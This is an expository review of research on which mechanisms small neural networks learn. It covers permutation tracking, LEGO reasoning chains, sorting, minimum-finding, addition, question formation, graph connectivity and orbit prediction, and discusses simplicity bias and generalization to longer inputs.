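In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied transformers that never learned to track the exact order over the whole training length. Their main networks had only four layers. One network, trained for five million updates on rearrangements of four objects, tracked the exact order reliably for only the first nine moves. From move 17 to move 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it got the exact order right 8.28% of the time, close to the 8.33% expected from guessing evenly among the 12 orders of that parity.

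A network's output probabilities can show whether it is guessing. The even rearrangements of four objects give 12 possible orders, which fall into three classes of four. One network chose the correct class 99.96% of the time but gave almost equal probability to the four orders in that class.

The classes these networks learned do not depend on the order of the moves. Parity is an example, because rearranging the moves does not change how many of them are odd. When Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier moves, the networks' predictions past the point where exact tracking ended hardly changed. They also proved that, on long random sequences, a predictor that ignores the order of the moves cannot do noticeably better than guessing uniformly at random within the correct class.

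If every move is an even rearrangement of five objects, the moves give no useful information about the result when their order is ignored. Beyond the first moves, the transformers' accuracy on this task was about one in 60, the same as guessing among the 60 possible arrangements. The same limitation can therefore look like competent partial tracking in one task and complete breakdown in another. The network does not follow a coherent wrong rule for the full answer in either case. Ordinary held-out data would also reveal these failures, because they occur at lengths the networks trained on.

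Not every transformer in the study ignored the order of the moves. With a different training method, five of 21 runs settled on finer classes, and at least one of those classes depended on the order.

Recurrent networks learned other kinds of partial solution before the full one. Zhang and Li examined six recurrent networks that learned to track even rearrangements of five objects. All six went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two objects but not the arrangement of the other three. Only three arrangements of those three objects make the whole order even, so accuracy at this stage was about one third. The three possible orders form a coset, like those that Stander and colleagues found in networks that combined two rearrangements.

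Zhang and Li showed that the recurrent networks used this information. They copied a network's activations along a few directions from one run into another, then let the second run continue with its own moves. Over the next 50 moves, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions matched the positions from the first run, updated for the second run's moves. All six networks later learned to track the state almost exactly, although one then lost this ability. A coherent partial answer can therefore be a temporary stage in learning, but the four-layer transformer remained stuck at one for millions of training updates.

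### A shortcut that hinders later learning

The examples so far come from networks that learned one task. A shortcut could also affect what a network learns next. Researchers have studied this with LEGO, a task that Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed to test chains of reasoning. A simple example is:

a = +1; b = −a; c = +b; d = −c

The network has to find the value of every variable from statements that appear in random order. Following the chain gives 1, −1, −1 and 1. A quicker way to find the last value, d, is to count the minus signs. The chain has two, and an even number leaves the starting value unchanged, so d must be 1. The network can then work backwards from d to find c.

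Zhang and colleagues found evidence that BERT used a shortcut of this kind, jumping to the end of the chain and working from both ends. They compared it with ALBERT, a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. Reusing weights makes it natural for a network to apply the same step repeatedly, like a loop in a computer program. When trained on the first six variables of a 12-variable chain, both models learned those six, but BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth and better than chance on the ninth.

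Two further results are consistent with ALBERT having learned a loop. Probes showed that it solved the variables at a steadier rate from layer to layer than BERT did. Varying the number of layers during ALBERT's training also improved its accuracy on longer chains. A network that has learned a loop should benefit from this, because extra rounds do no harm once it has found every value.

Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained both models on three LEGO tasks one after another. Each task was in effect the light switch with different labels. In the first, "reflect" switched the value between "spin" and "mirror", and "val" left it unchanged. They trained the models on chains of four variables and also tested them on a fifth and sixth variable.

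Both models reached 100% on the fourth variable of the first task, but only ALBERT generalized to the fifth and sixth, where BERT scored about 50%. ALBERT also learned the later tasks faster, as expected if it could reuse its method with new labels. BERT gained less from the earlier training, and in one of four runs it failed to learn the fourth variable of the new tasks at all.

The difference was easier to examine in smaller versions of the models with one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, each statement attended mainly to the one before it in the chain, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, every statement attended to a single token in the first statement. These patterns suggest different mechanisms, but Redman and colleagues did not intervene on them and acknowledge that they have no causal evidence that ALBERT runs a loop.

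ALBERT still forgot earlier tasks even though it had learned a loop. After either model was trained on a new task, its accuracy on the previous one fell to almost zero. Guessing between the old task's two labels would have given 50%, so the models may have been answering with labels from the new task, though Redman and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the models gave. Keeping 1% of the old examples in the training data prevented almost all of the forgetting.

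Replaying old examples was not enough when the models had to combine tasks. Redman and colleagues trained the small models on tasks that shared a label, then tested them on chains that moved between the tasks. On the fifth variable, ALBERT scored about 35% without replay and nearly 60% with it, compared with 85% when it trained on the combined task from the start. Training on chains that gradually joined the tasks brought ALBERT close to that 85%. After the same training, BERT still scored lower than when it trained on the combined task from the start, even though the last stage used the full combined task. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's early shortcut had become entrenched.

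The result shows that BERT's earlier training hindered its later learning, but it is less clear why. BERT and ALBERT differ in more than the solution they learn. ALBERT has fewer weights because its layers share them, and the largest BERT models trained less reliably. Zhang and colleagues had tested whether the number of weights mattered by training a BERT with about as many as ALBERT. That model failed even on chains of the training length, so the test gives little evidence about how it would have generalized had it learned the task. A stronger test would compare BERT networks that learned different solutions to the first task and check whether those with the shortcut did worse on the next.

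It is also unclear whether BERT guesses on longer chains or consistently applies a wrong rule. A score of 50% on the fifth variable would fit guessing, but if half of the steps leave the value unchanged, it would equally fit a network that always repeated the fourth variable's value.

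## Does the simpler solution generalize better? Evidence from sorting and minimum-finding

Neural networks have a simplicity bias if training tends to find simple solutions when more complicated ones would fit the data equally well. Many researchers also claim that simple solutions generalize better. Together, these two ideas would help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. They would also suggest trusting the network with the simplest mechanism. The bracket task gives a reason for caution, because EQUAL-COUNT is simpler than NESTED but fails on strings such as `))((`.

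### Where the idea comes from

An early argument for both claims came from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Some functions came up far more often than others, and all the common ones were simple, meaning that their lists of outputs could be compressed into a short description. If many more settings of the weights give simple functions than complicated ones, training is more likely to end at a simple one. They expected this bias to help on real problems because those problems probably have simple structure too. When they trained the network on more complex functions, it generalized less well.

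Similarly, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* that transformers trained on text learn interactions among a few tokens before interactions among many.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are easy for a transformer to carry out. It proposes that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data, so it will handle longer inputs if that program does. Sorting takes one line of RASP-L, and the paper's transformers sorted lists of 50 numbers well if the maximum length in training was at least 35. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) often recovered short programs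 in a related language from transformers that worked on longer inputs. This is good evidence that a transformer can handle longer inputs with a simple program, but it doesn't show that transformers with simple programs usually do.

### Reasons to doubt that simple means general

A simple solution can also be a shortcut. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the picture. The networks used only the digit, which is easier to recognize. On some artificial datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less accurately than the others, so the bias also hurt their performance on data like the training data.

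How much a network gains from a more complicated solution may depend on how much data it has. In Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the preferred solution is the one that minimizes

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.5, and a better rule has L = 600 and D = 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 1,250 examples, and the better rule is cheaper after that.

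Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of digits in which colour offered a shortcut. Across experiments, the amount of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions. With enough data, the networks began to rely on complicated watermarks that could mislead them on new data, so more data was not always better. In the bracket task, D is zero for both EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, so the rule with the shorter description is preferred at every N.

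It is also hard to say what makes one solution simpler than another. Simplicity could mean a short description, a smooth function or small weights (which gradient descent provably favours in some linear models), and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the standard theorems of learning theory concern the simplicity of a whole class of candidate models. They know of no comparable theorem for individual models under any of these definitions. The standard theorems also assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, so they would not cover a network that trains on short lists and then has to sort long ones.

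Other results suggest that the simplicity bias itself varies. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the bias depends on design choices, such as the function each neuron applies to its input, and that it helps on average but not on every task. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that the bias grows stronger late in training in certain small networks. Their image experiments supported the idea that features from the middle of training can be more useful on unfamiliar data.

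### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, compared simpler and more complicated solutions to sorting. They trained two-layer transformers, although one attention layer is enough for the task. Each input was a list of 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from a range such as 1 to 256, followed by a separator. The network then wrote the numbers from smallest to largest, so at each step it had to find the smallest number in the list that was larger than the last one it wrote.

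Each layer had one attention head, which made the networks easier to study. The researchers left out positional encodings, which represent each token's position, because a network that relies on them may fail at positions that weren't in its training data. They gave every network the same training data in the same order and varied only the initial weights.

The trained networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly. To find out whether a network needed its second attention layer, the researchers disabled that layer and measured the percentage of lists the network still sorted correctly, which they call removability. Removability was close to either 100% or 0% in every sorting network. Disabling the first attention layer reduced accuracy to zero in all of them.

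Gatmiry and colleagues call a network single-stage if it can do without the second attention layer and two-stage if it cannot. Single-stage networks are simpler in that they need only one attention layer. But the two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly, up to lists containing every number in the range, while the single-stage networks became less accurate as the lists grew.

### Longer lists are more crowded

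The range of possible numbers stays the same as the lists get longer, so neighbouring numbers in the sorted list move closer together. For K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and on average a fraction K/N of the gaps are exactly 1. With N = 256:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
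| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A training list of 16 numbers therefore contains about one gap of 1, but it hardly ever contains many numbers close together. Suppose the network has just written 40. A typical list contains only about one of the numbers from 41 to 55. If the list is 40 to 55 in shuffled order, it contains all fifteen, and the network has to pick out 41.

Random sampling can produce a list of 16 consecutive numbers, but the chance is about 2 in 10²³, and training used about 250 million lists. As in the comparison of binary numbers, the inputs that distinguish the two solutions are possible but too rare to influence training.

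Single-stage networks failed on such lists even when the lists were short, while two-stage networks sorted them correctly. The attention patterns suggest why. In a single-stage network, the attention head usually gives the most weight to the correct next number but also gives some to larger numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that later parts of the network select the answer from these candidates. In the single-stage network, about 3.6 numbers received more than 4% of the attention at the training length, and about 8.7 did at eight times that length. In the first attention layer of a two-stage network, the figures were about 1.5 and 3.1.

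Training on longer lists, which contain more small gaps, made single-stage networks better at lists of closely spaced numbers. After training on lists of 32, they got 89% of the predictions right on 32 consecutive numbers, which means three or four errors per list. After training on lists of 64, they made no errors on 64 consecutive numbers. But training on longer lists also reduced the largest gap between neighbours that networks could handle, because large gaps had become rare in training. Two-stage networks could usually handle larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length.

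Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) had already found both parts of this problem in *Neural Execution Engines*. They trained transformers to sort lists of up to eight numbers, and accuracy fell below 10% on lists of 100. The networks often confused close numbers, such as 53 and 54, and their attention became less focused on longer lists. The newer experiments connect these problems, because close numbers are more common in longer lists.

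Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, also found that the gaps in the training lists affect what a network learns. They studied one-layer transformers with two heads and measured complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Some networks became simpler during training even without weight decay, which supports the claim that training favours simple solutions. But for networks trained on closely spaced numbers, the loss on more widely spaced lists rose as the solution became simpler. The simpler solution seems to have been more specialized to the training lists.

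### How two attention layers share the work

Gatmiry and colleagues think that two-stage networks handle crowded lists better because each attention layer specializes in different gaps. When the next number is close, the first attention layer can often find it. When the next number is farther away, that layer attends more to the separator and to numbers already written, and the network relies more on the second attention layer. Disabling the second attention layer left accuracy at 100% for gaps of 1 in most two-stage networks, but lowered it in some.

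To test this causally, the researchers tried to make 23 two-stage networks write a wrong number of their choice:

- They made the first attention layer attend to the chosen number, but changed only the information that bypasses the second attention layer. This often worked when the correct gap was 1, with large differences between networks. It worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at a gap of 20.
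- They made the second attention layer attend to the chosen number. This worked nearly every time at all the gaps they tested.

These interventions are good evidence that the first layer's direct influence on the answer fades as the gap grows. They do not show that the layers divide the work cleanly, because the second layer can also determine the answer at small gaps. They also do not show that this division lets the networks handle longer lists, which the researchers present as a hypothesis. Networks trained on lists of only four numbers provide some further support. Among the two-stage networks, those whose first layer paid more attention to the input at gaps of 1 were more accurate on lists of 256 (a correlation of 0.77).

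The researchers hypothesize that, at medium gaps, the first layer also helps the second by providing a hint, a rough upper limit on the next number. If the current number is 250 and the hint is 280, the second layer only has to search between them. In tests with 250 as the current number, they forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the forced target, and that number rose with the target before levelling off at about 300. The pattern did not hold when the target was very close to 250, so hinting may not explain success on the most crowded lists.

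A further experiment shows that a network does not need a second attention layer to sort long lists. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer networks with two heads in each layer. At one setting, all of these networks were single-stage, yet all sorted longer lists successfully. One-layer networks with two heads also succeeded, but those with one head did not. Two heads might divide the computation much as two layers do, but the researchers did not establish this. Even for sorting, then, removability is a poor guide to whether a network can handle longer lists once a layer has more than one head.

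### Small changes to the initial weights

The same experiments test whether training favours the simpler solution. When the random initial weights in both layers had a standard deviation of 0.01, which sets their typical size, and the numbers ran from 1 to 128, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's standard deviation was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights learns sooner, and that if this is the first layer, it may solve the task before the second becomes useful.

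Other settings mattered as well. Nearly all networks were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, but most were two-stage when they went up to 512. The share of two-stage networks fell from 100% to zero as the researchers increased the length of the list of numbers that represents each token from 32 to 80. They infer that networks use the second layer when the task is hard relative to their capacity. Any preference for the simpler solution therefore depends heavily on the set-up. (The effect of weight decay also depends on the set-up, since it favours different bracket rules in networks of different depths.)

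Networks with four layers did not tend to learn the simplest solution either. None of 50 networks could sort with the first attention layer alone when all layers started with weights of the same typical size, but 14 of 50 could when the later layers started with smaller weights. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while the networks that used more layers succeeded.

These results complicate the prediction that transformers will sort longer lists because sorting has a short program. Zhou and colleagues also require training data varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on other inputs, and they trained on lists of many lengths. Training on a single length may help explain why some of the later networks failed, but not why others trained on exactly the same lists succeeded.

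### The opposite result for finding the minimum

Finding the smallest number in a list is the first step of sorting, and one attention layer can do it. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of two-layer network to find the minimum of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Some networks again needed the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the networks that did not need it did better on longer lists.

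Two-stage networks made more errors when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks made fewer errors than two-stage networks on those lists, but more on lists with duplicates.

Duplicates may be difficult because of how attention works. A head gives each token a score and then weights it in proportion to e raised to that score. Suppose the minimum has score a₁, and n copies of the next number each have score a₂. For the minimum to receive more weight than all the copies together,

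e^a₁ > n × e^a₂, so a₁ − a₂ > ln n.

The minimum's score must lead by about 0.7 with two copies and by about 3 with twenty. The researchers suggest that a second attention layer may help make this distinction.

Duplicates also become more common in longer lists. About 3% of the training lists contain duplicates, but a list of 128 numbers from the same range contains about two matching pairs on average. The explanation therefore holds only if crowding near the minimum causes more errors than duplicates do. The cause of the reversal is less well established than the reversal, because Gatmiry and colleagues leave a closer study of these networks to later work.

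### What removability can predict

Their third task was to pay an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 30, the correct output is the remainders 18, 6, 1 and 0. The researchers trained networks on sets of eight coins and tested them on larger sets. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better. But the relationship was weaker, and many networks lost some but not all of their accuracy without that layer.

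In one-head sorting networks, a low removability score predicts success on longer lists, but in minimum-finding it predicts worse performance. A researcher who had studied only sorting would choose the wrong networks for minimum-finding, even though the measurement was accurate. Removability measures whether a network needs its second attention layer, but not whether that layer helps with the inputs that become common in longer lists. Researchers would have to test some networks on longer inputs before using it on a new task, or understand the mechanisms well enough to work out where each one fails.

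## What decides which mechanism a network learns?

Chance, the training data, the network's design and the task itself all influence which mechanism a network learns. For example, small changes to the initial weights can change which sorting method it learns, and training it first on a preliminary task can steer it towards one way of tracking a shuffle.

### Two outcomes from the same training

Long addition is a convenient way to test the role of chance, because networks that add perfectly at familiar lengths can differ greatly on longer ones. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100. To make the task easier, they had the network write each answer from the last digit to the first, so that each digit depended only on two input digits and a carry.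 They also added letters to mark digits with the same place value. With the letters but without the reversal, 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

Their best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. But when they trained ten networks on the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights, all ten were perfect on familiar lengths, while their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The order of the data also affected the results, though hardly at all for some initial weights.

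A low score here need not mean that the network learned a different procedure, because a sum counted as correct only if every digit was correct. A network with a 99% chance of getting each digit right would score only about 37% on 100-digit answers, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, Zhou and colleagues found that more than 90% of the remaining errors involved a single digit. Those networks seem to have been adding properly, with occasional slips.

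Ten runs are too few to show whether the outcomes spread out evenly or fall into groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of networks of each size on two tasks:

- Addition, in the same format, with up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. They used 200 seeds per size.
- Counting, in which the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The sequences had up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. They used 250 seeds per size.

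At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer inputs and one that mostly failed. All-or-nothing scoring could have created this split, so the researchers also measured each network's loss on the worst token of each answer and still found two groups.

Network size affected the odds of success. On addition, the smallest networks all failed, and highly successful ones appeared abruptly at three layers or at two attention heads per layer. Above those sizes, the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually. Because networks of the same size could succeed or fail depending on the seed, a researcher who trained one network of each size might see several failures followed by a sudden success, and wrongly conclude that only the last network was large enough.

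Making networks wider did not always help. In the counting task, one-layer networks were nearly perfect on lengths seen in training, but none, at any width, generalized to longer ones. As four-layer networks got wider, the share that succeeded first fell and then rose, while the average accuracy of the successful ones kept improving.

These scores show how often networks fail on longer inputs, but not what the failing networks compute. McCoy and colleagues' question-formation task is more informative because the wrong rule predicts a particular wrong answer. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, MOVE-MAIN scores 100% and MOVE-FIRST scores 0%. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks per setting on this task. With three layers, most networks scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. The six-layer networks were more consistent, with most scoring 100% and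 some scoring 0% because they followed the wrong rule.

### Sentences that favour a rule without stating it

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the sentences a network only copies in the question-formation task largely determine which rule it learns for questions.

The researchers compared two kinds of sentence. In centre-embedded sentences, such as "my unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause separates the subject from its verb. In right-branching sentences, such as "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end. The researchers kept all the training questions, on which MOVE-MAIN and MOVE-FIRST agree, and changed only the sentences the networks were trained to copy. They trained 50 networks on each version of the training data.

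| Sentences for copying | Rule on discriminating questions |
|---|---|
| None | No network learned MOVE-MAIN |
| Right-branching only | No network learned MOVE-MAIN |
| Centre-embedded only | Networks strongly favoured MOVE-MAIN |

Every network scored 100% on familiar questions. Copying a sentence never shows which auxiliary to move, so its effect on how networks form questions must be indirect. Qin and colleagues point out that these networks learn to predict every next word, including the words of the sentences they copy. In a right-branching sentence, the subject stands next to its verb, so a network can predict the verb from its neighbours. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the subject from its verb, so tracking the sentence's structure is more efficient. A network that tracks structure can then use it to form questions. The effect is better established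 than this explanation, which depends on what the networks represent internally.

The same researchers found a similar pattern when networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching sentences in which the subject and the noun nearest the verb called for different verb forms, as expected if they made the verb agree with the nearest noun. As the share of centre-embedded sentences rose towards 50%, most networks learned to make the verb agree with the subject.

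Mixing the two kinds of copied sentence made training less predictable. In some runs, accuracy on the discriminating questions swung up and down while the training loss and the accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady. Qin and colleagues saved each network every 2,000 steps and measured instability by the average change in accuracy from one saved copy to the next:

instability = average of |accuracy now − accuracy 2,000 steps earlier|

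All the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0%. When 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching, the same data produced stable runs of both kinds. In an unstable run, the rule the network seems to follow can depend on when training stops, and the ordinary training curves don't show this.

The variety of the sentences had a separate effect. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same structure, so the researchers counted them as one. They then varied the number of distinct structures among centre-embedded sentences:

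- With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks followed MOVE-MAIN only on structures they had seen.
- With 5 to 20, training was unstable.
- With 50 or more, the networks reliably followed MOVE-MAIN on new structures as well.

Variety in the training data led networks to learn a general rule, but the mix of sentences determined which rule they learned. The researchers repeated the experiment with copied sentences that were 99% right-branching, and varied the structures in the other 1%. More variety again made the networks more consistent, but this time they consistently followed MOVE-FIRST.

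### Problems beyond the network's reach

Sometimes a network learns a shortcut because its training data include problems it cannot solve in the intended way. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. The network receives a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links, and must determine whether a path connects each pair of nodes.

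Matrix multiplication can determine exactly which nodes are connected by a path. Let A be a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j are linked or are the same node, and a 0 otherwise. The entry in row i and column j of Aᵏ counts the ways to get from i to j in k steps, where a step may stay in place, so it is positive exactly when the nodes are at most k links apart. In the chain 1–2–3–4, for example, the entry for nodes 1 and 2 is already positive in A, the entry for 1 and 3 becomes positive in A², and the entry for 1 and 4 in A³. A high enough power of A therefore has a positive entry for every pair of nodes joined by a path.

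An attention layer can triple the distance covered so far. It multiplies two copies of the table when it compares the nodes with one another, then multiplies in a third when it uses the result to mix the nodes' contents. One layer can reach A³, two can reach A⁹, and L layers can reach A to the power 3ᴸ.

Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph whose diameter (the greatest distance between any two connected nodes) is at most 3ᴸ. They also proved that 3ᴸ, which they call the network's capacity, is the limit if no weight is negative. The number of nodes matters less than how they are arranged. A hub linked to a thousand other nodes gives a diameter of 2, but a chain of eleven nodes has a diameter of 10, which is too much for two layers.

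The task also has a shortcut, which is to count each node's links. In random graphs, two nodes that each have many links usually belong to the same large cluster, so guessing that they are connected is often right. The guess fails on two separate cliques, where every node is linked to all the others in its own clique but to none in the other.

An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs, but it almost never got every pair of nodes right when the graph consisted of two chains of ten nodes or two cliques of ten. Both tests were within its capacity, because two layers can handle a diameter of up to 9, and the chains have a diameter of 9 and the cliques a diameter of 1. Adding layers did not solve the problem.

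Their analysis of the simplified transformer explains why. Early in training, both the matrix method and link-counting help, so both grow stronger. After that, the outcome depends on the training graphs:

- Disconnected graphs weaken link-counting, because it connects nodes that have no path between them.
- Connected graphs beyond the network's capacity strengthen it. The matrix method misses the most distant pairs, and link-counting can still mark them as connected.

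In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this shortcut adds accuracy that the intended mechanism cannot provide in a network of that depth. EQUAL-COUNT has no such advantage over NESTED, so the graph result does not explain why a network would learn to count brackets.

The explanation suggests training only on graphs within the network's capacity. When Ye and colleagues did this, link-counting almost disappeared from the weights of a simplified one-layer network. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9 succeeded on the two chains and generalized better to the cliques. Including a small share of graphs beyond capacity did no harm, but removing too many hard graphs did. One-layer networks, which have a capacity of 3, failed to learn a general solution when no training graph had a diameter above 2.

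So training on a narrower range of examples can produce a more general mechanism, if the mechanism could not have handled the examples left out. To choose which examples to leave out, a designer has to know the network's capacity for the task. The proofs establish this capacity for a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, and experiments on small graphs suggest that ordinary transformers have the same limit, but for most tasks nobody knows the capacity.

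### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well without representing the law that generated its data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived those orbits from a law of force:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. The researchers then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics.

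They used what they call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others when the data leave the answer open. The method differs from the probes described earlier, because it does not read the network's activations. It retrains the network and looks at how it extrapolates:

1. Choose the state that the network should have learned to track. For orbits, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
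2. Generate many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states get related predictions across the datasets, and compare the result with a learner that receives the true state directly.

The light switch from the state-tracking experiments is a simple example. Starting from off, the inputs 1, 1 and 0, 0 both leave the light off, while 1, 0 leaves it on. Suppose each dataset assigns a random label to each state. A network that extrapolates from the state of the light should give 1, 1 and 0, 0 the same label in every dataset, and should give 1, 1 and 1, 0 different labels whenever the two states have different labels. The second check is needed because a network that gave every input the same label would pass the first.

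The orbit network did poorly on the probe. It often treated orbits with very different states alike, and orbits with similar states differently. It was also trained to predict the force on each planet, and a search for a formula that fitted its predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a learner that had the true state.

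Two other tasks had exact discrete states. In one, a marker moved left or right, or stayed put, along a line of up to five positions. After training, every type of network predicted only legal moves, but the transformer was less consistent than the recurrent networks at treating alike the sequences that ended in the same position. With five positions, it scored 0.48 out of 1 for this consistency, while an LSTM scored 0.78. In the board game Othello, a transformer trained on millions of games scored no better on the same measure than one trained on none (0.70 against 0.71). The networks tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves, which is enough information to predict legal moves but not to reconstruct the board.

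Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argued that the design of the orbit network was to blame, and changed three things:

- The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate list of numbers for each, so neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, a probe could recover the true coordinates only roughly. The new networks received coordinates as ordinary numbers.
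- Small errors then built up when a network used its own predictions to make further ones. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made it more robust.
- The researchers varied the context length, which is how many past positions the network can see.

Newton's mechanics needs only two past positions. If p(t) is the position at time t and Δt is a short interval, then

p(t + Δt) ≈ 2p(t) − p(t − Δt) + acceleration × (Δt)².

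The last two positions give the current motion, and the force gives the acceleration. But fitting an ellipse to past positions is easier with a long history. The researchers trained ordinary probes to read both kinds of quantity from the networks' activations. The table shows the share of variance the best probes explained.

| Past positions available | Force (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
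|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with the longer context also made better predictions, so someone choosing the most accurate network would have chosen the Keplerian one. Limiting the context, like the recency bias that helped transformers track parity one step at a time, makes it harder for the network to use a method that draws on the whole history.

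The two studies show less than their titles suggest. Both conclude that accurate prediction does not show that a network has learned Newton's law, and the second finds that context length changes which quantities are easy to read from the network. But Liu and colleagues relied on ordinary probes, which can find information that the network may not use. They also did not run the test that the earlier study's network failed, so we don't know whether a network with a short context would apply Newton's law to a new task. Their data were simpler too, with one planet per orbit and a single time interval. They speculate that a Newtonian network would do better on unfamiliar orbits.

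Whether the Keplerian network learned a shortcut is also debatable. If the task covers only planets on elliptical orbits, fitting ellipses can give the right position every time, so it is an intended mechanism. It is a shortcut if the designers also want the network to handle cases such as two stars pulling on the same planet.

### Tables that can be completed

So far the task has stayed fixed while chance, data or design varied, but the task may matter too. For some tasks, nearly any sensible way of fitting the training examples might also give the right answers on unseen ones, while for others none could. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved a result of each kind in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*.

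A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column, as in a completed sudoku. The table for addition modulo 97 is a Latin square because each row is the previous row shifted by one place. A network is trained on some of the cells and has to predict the rest.

Gu and colleagues study an idealized end point of training with weight decay. Let θ stand for all the weights, and let F_a(u, v) be the score that the network gives to answer a in row u and column v. The minimum-norm solution set contains every choice of θ that makes the sum of the squared weights as small as possible while satisfying, in each observed cell with correct answer y,

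F_y(u, v) ≥ 1 + F_a(u, v) for every other answer a.

Without the required lead of 1, a network could shrink its weights towards zero and still give the same answers. Several networks may tie for the smallest weights. They all agree on the observed cells but may differ on the others.

Their first theorem concerns abelian groups, in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, as in addition. The network is trained on a fixed fraction of the cells, chosen at random. As the group gets larger, even the worst network in the minimum-norm solution set approaches 100% accuracy on the remaining cells, with probability approaching 1.

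The proof uses a network much like the rotation algorithm, which can fill in the whole table with fairly small weights. Every network in the set must therefore have weights at least as small. Networks with such small weights can be wrong on a substantial part of the table in only a limited number of ways. For each of these ways, a random sample of cells is extremely unlikely to miss all the errors. In a large enough table, even the sum of these small probabilities is close to zero.

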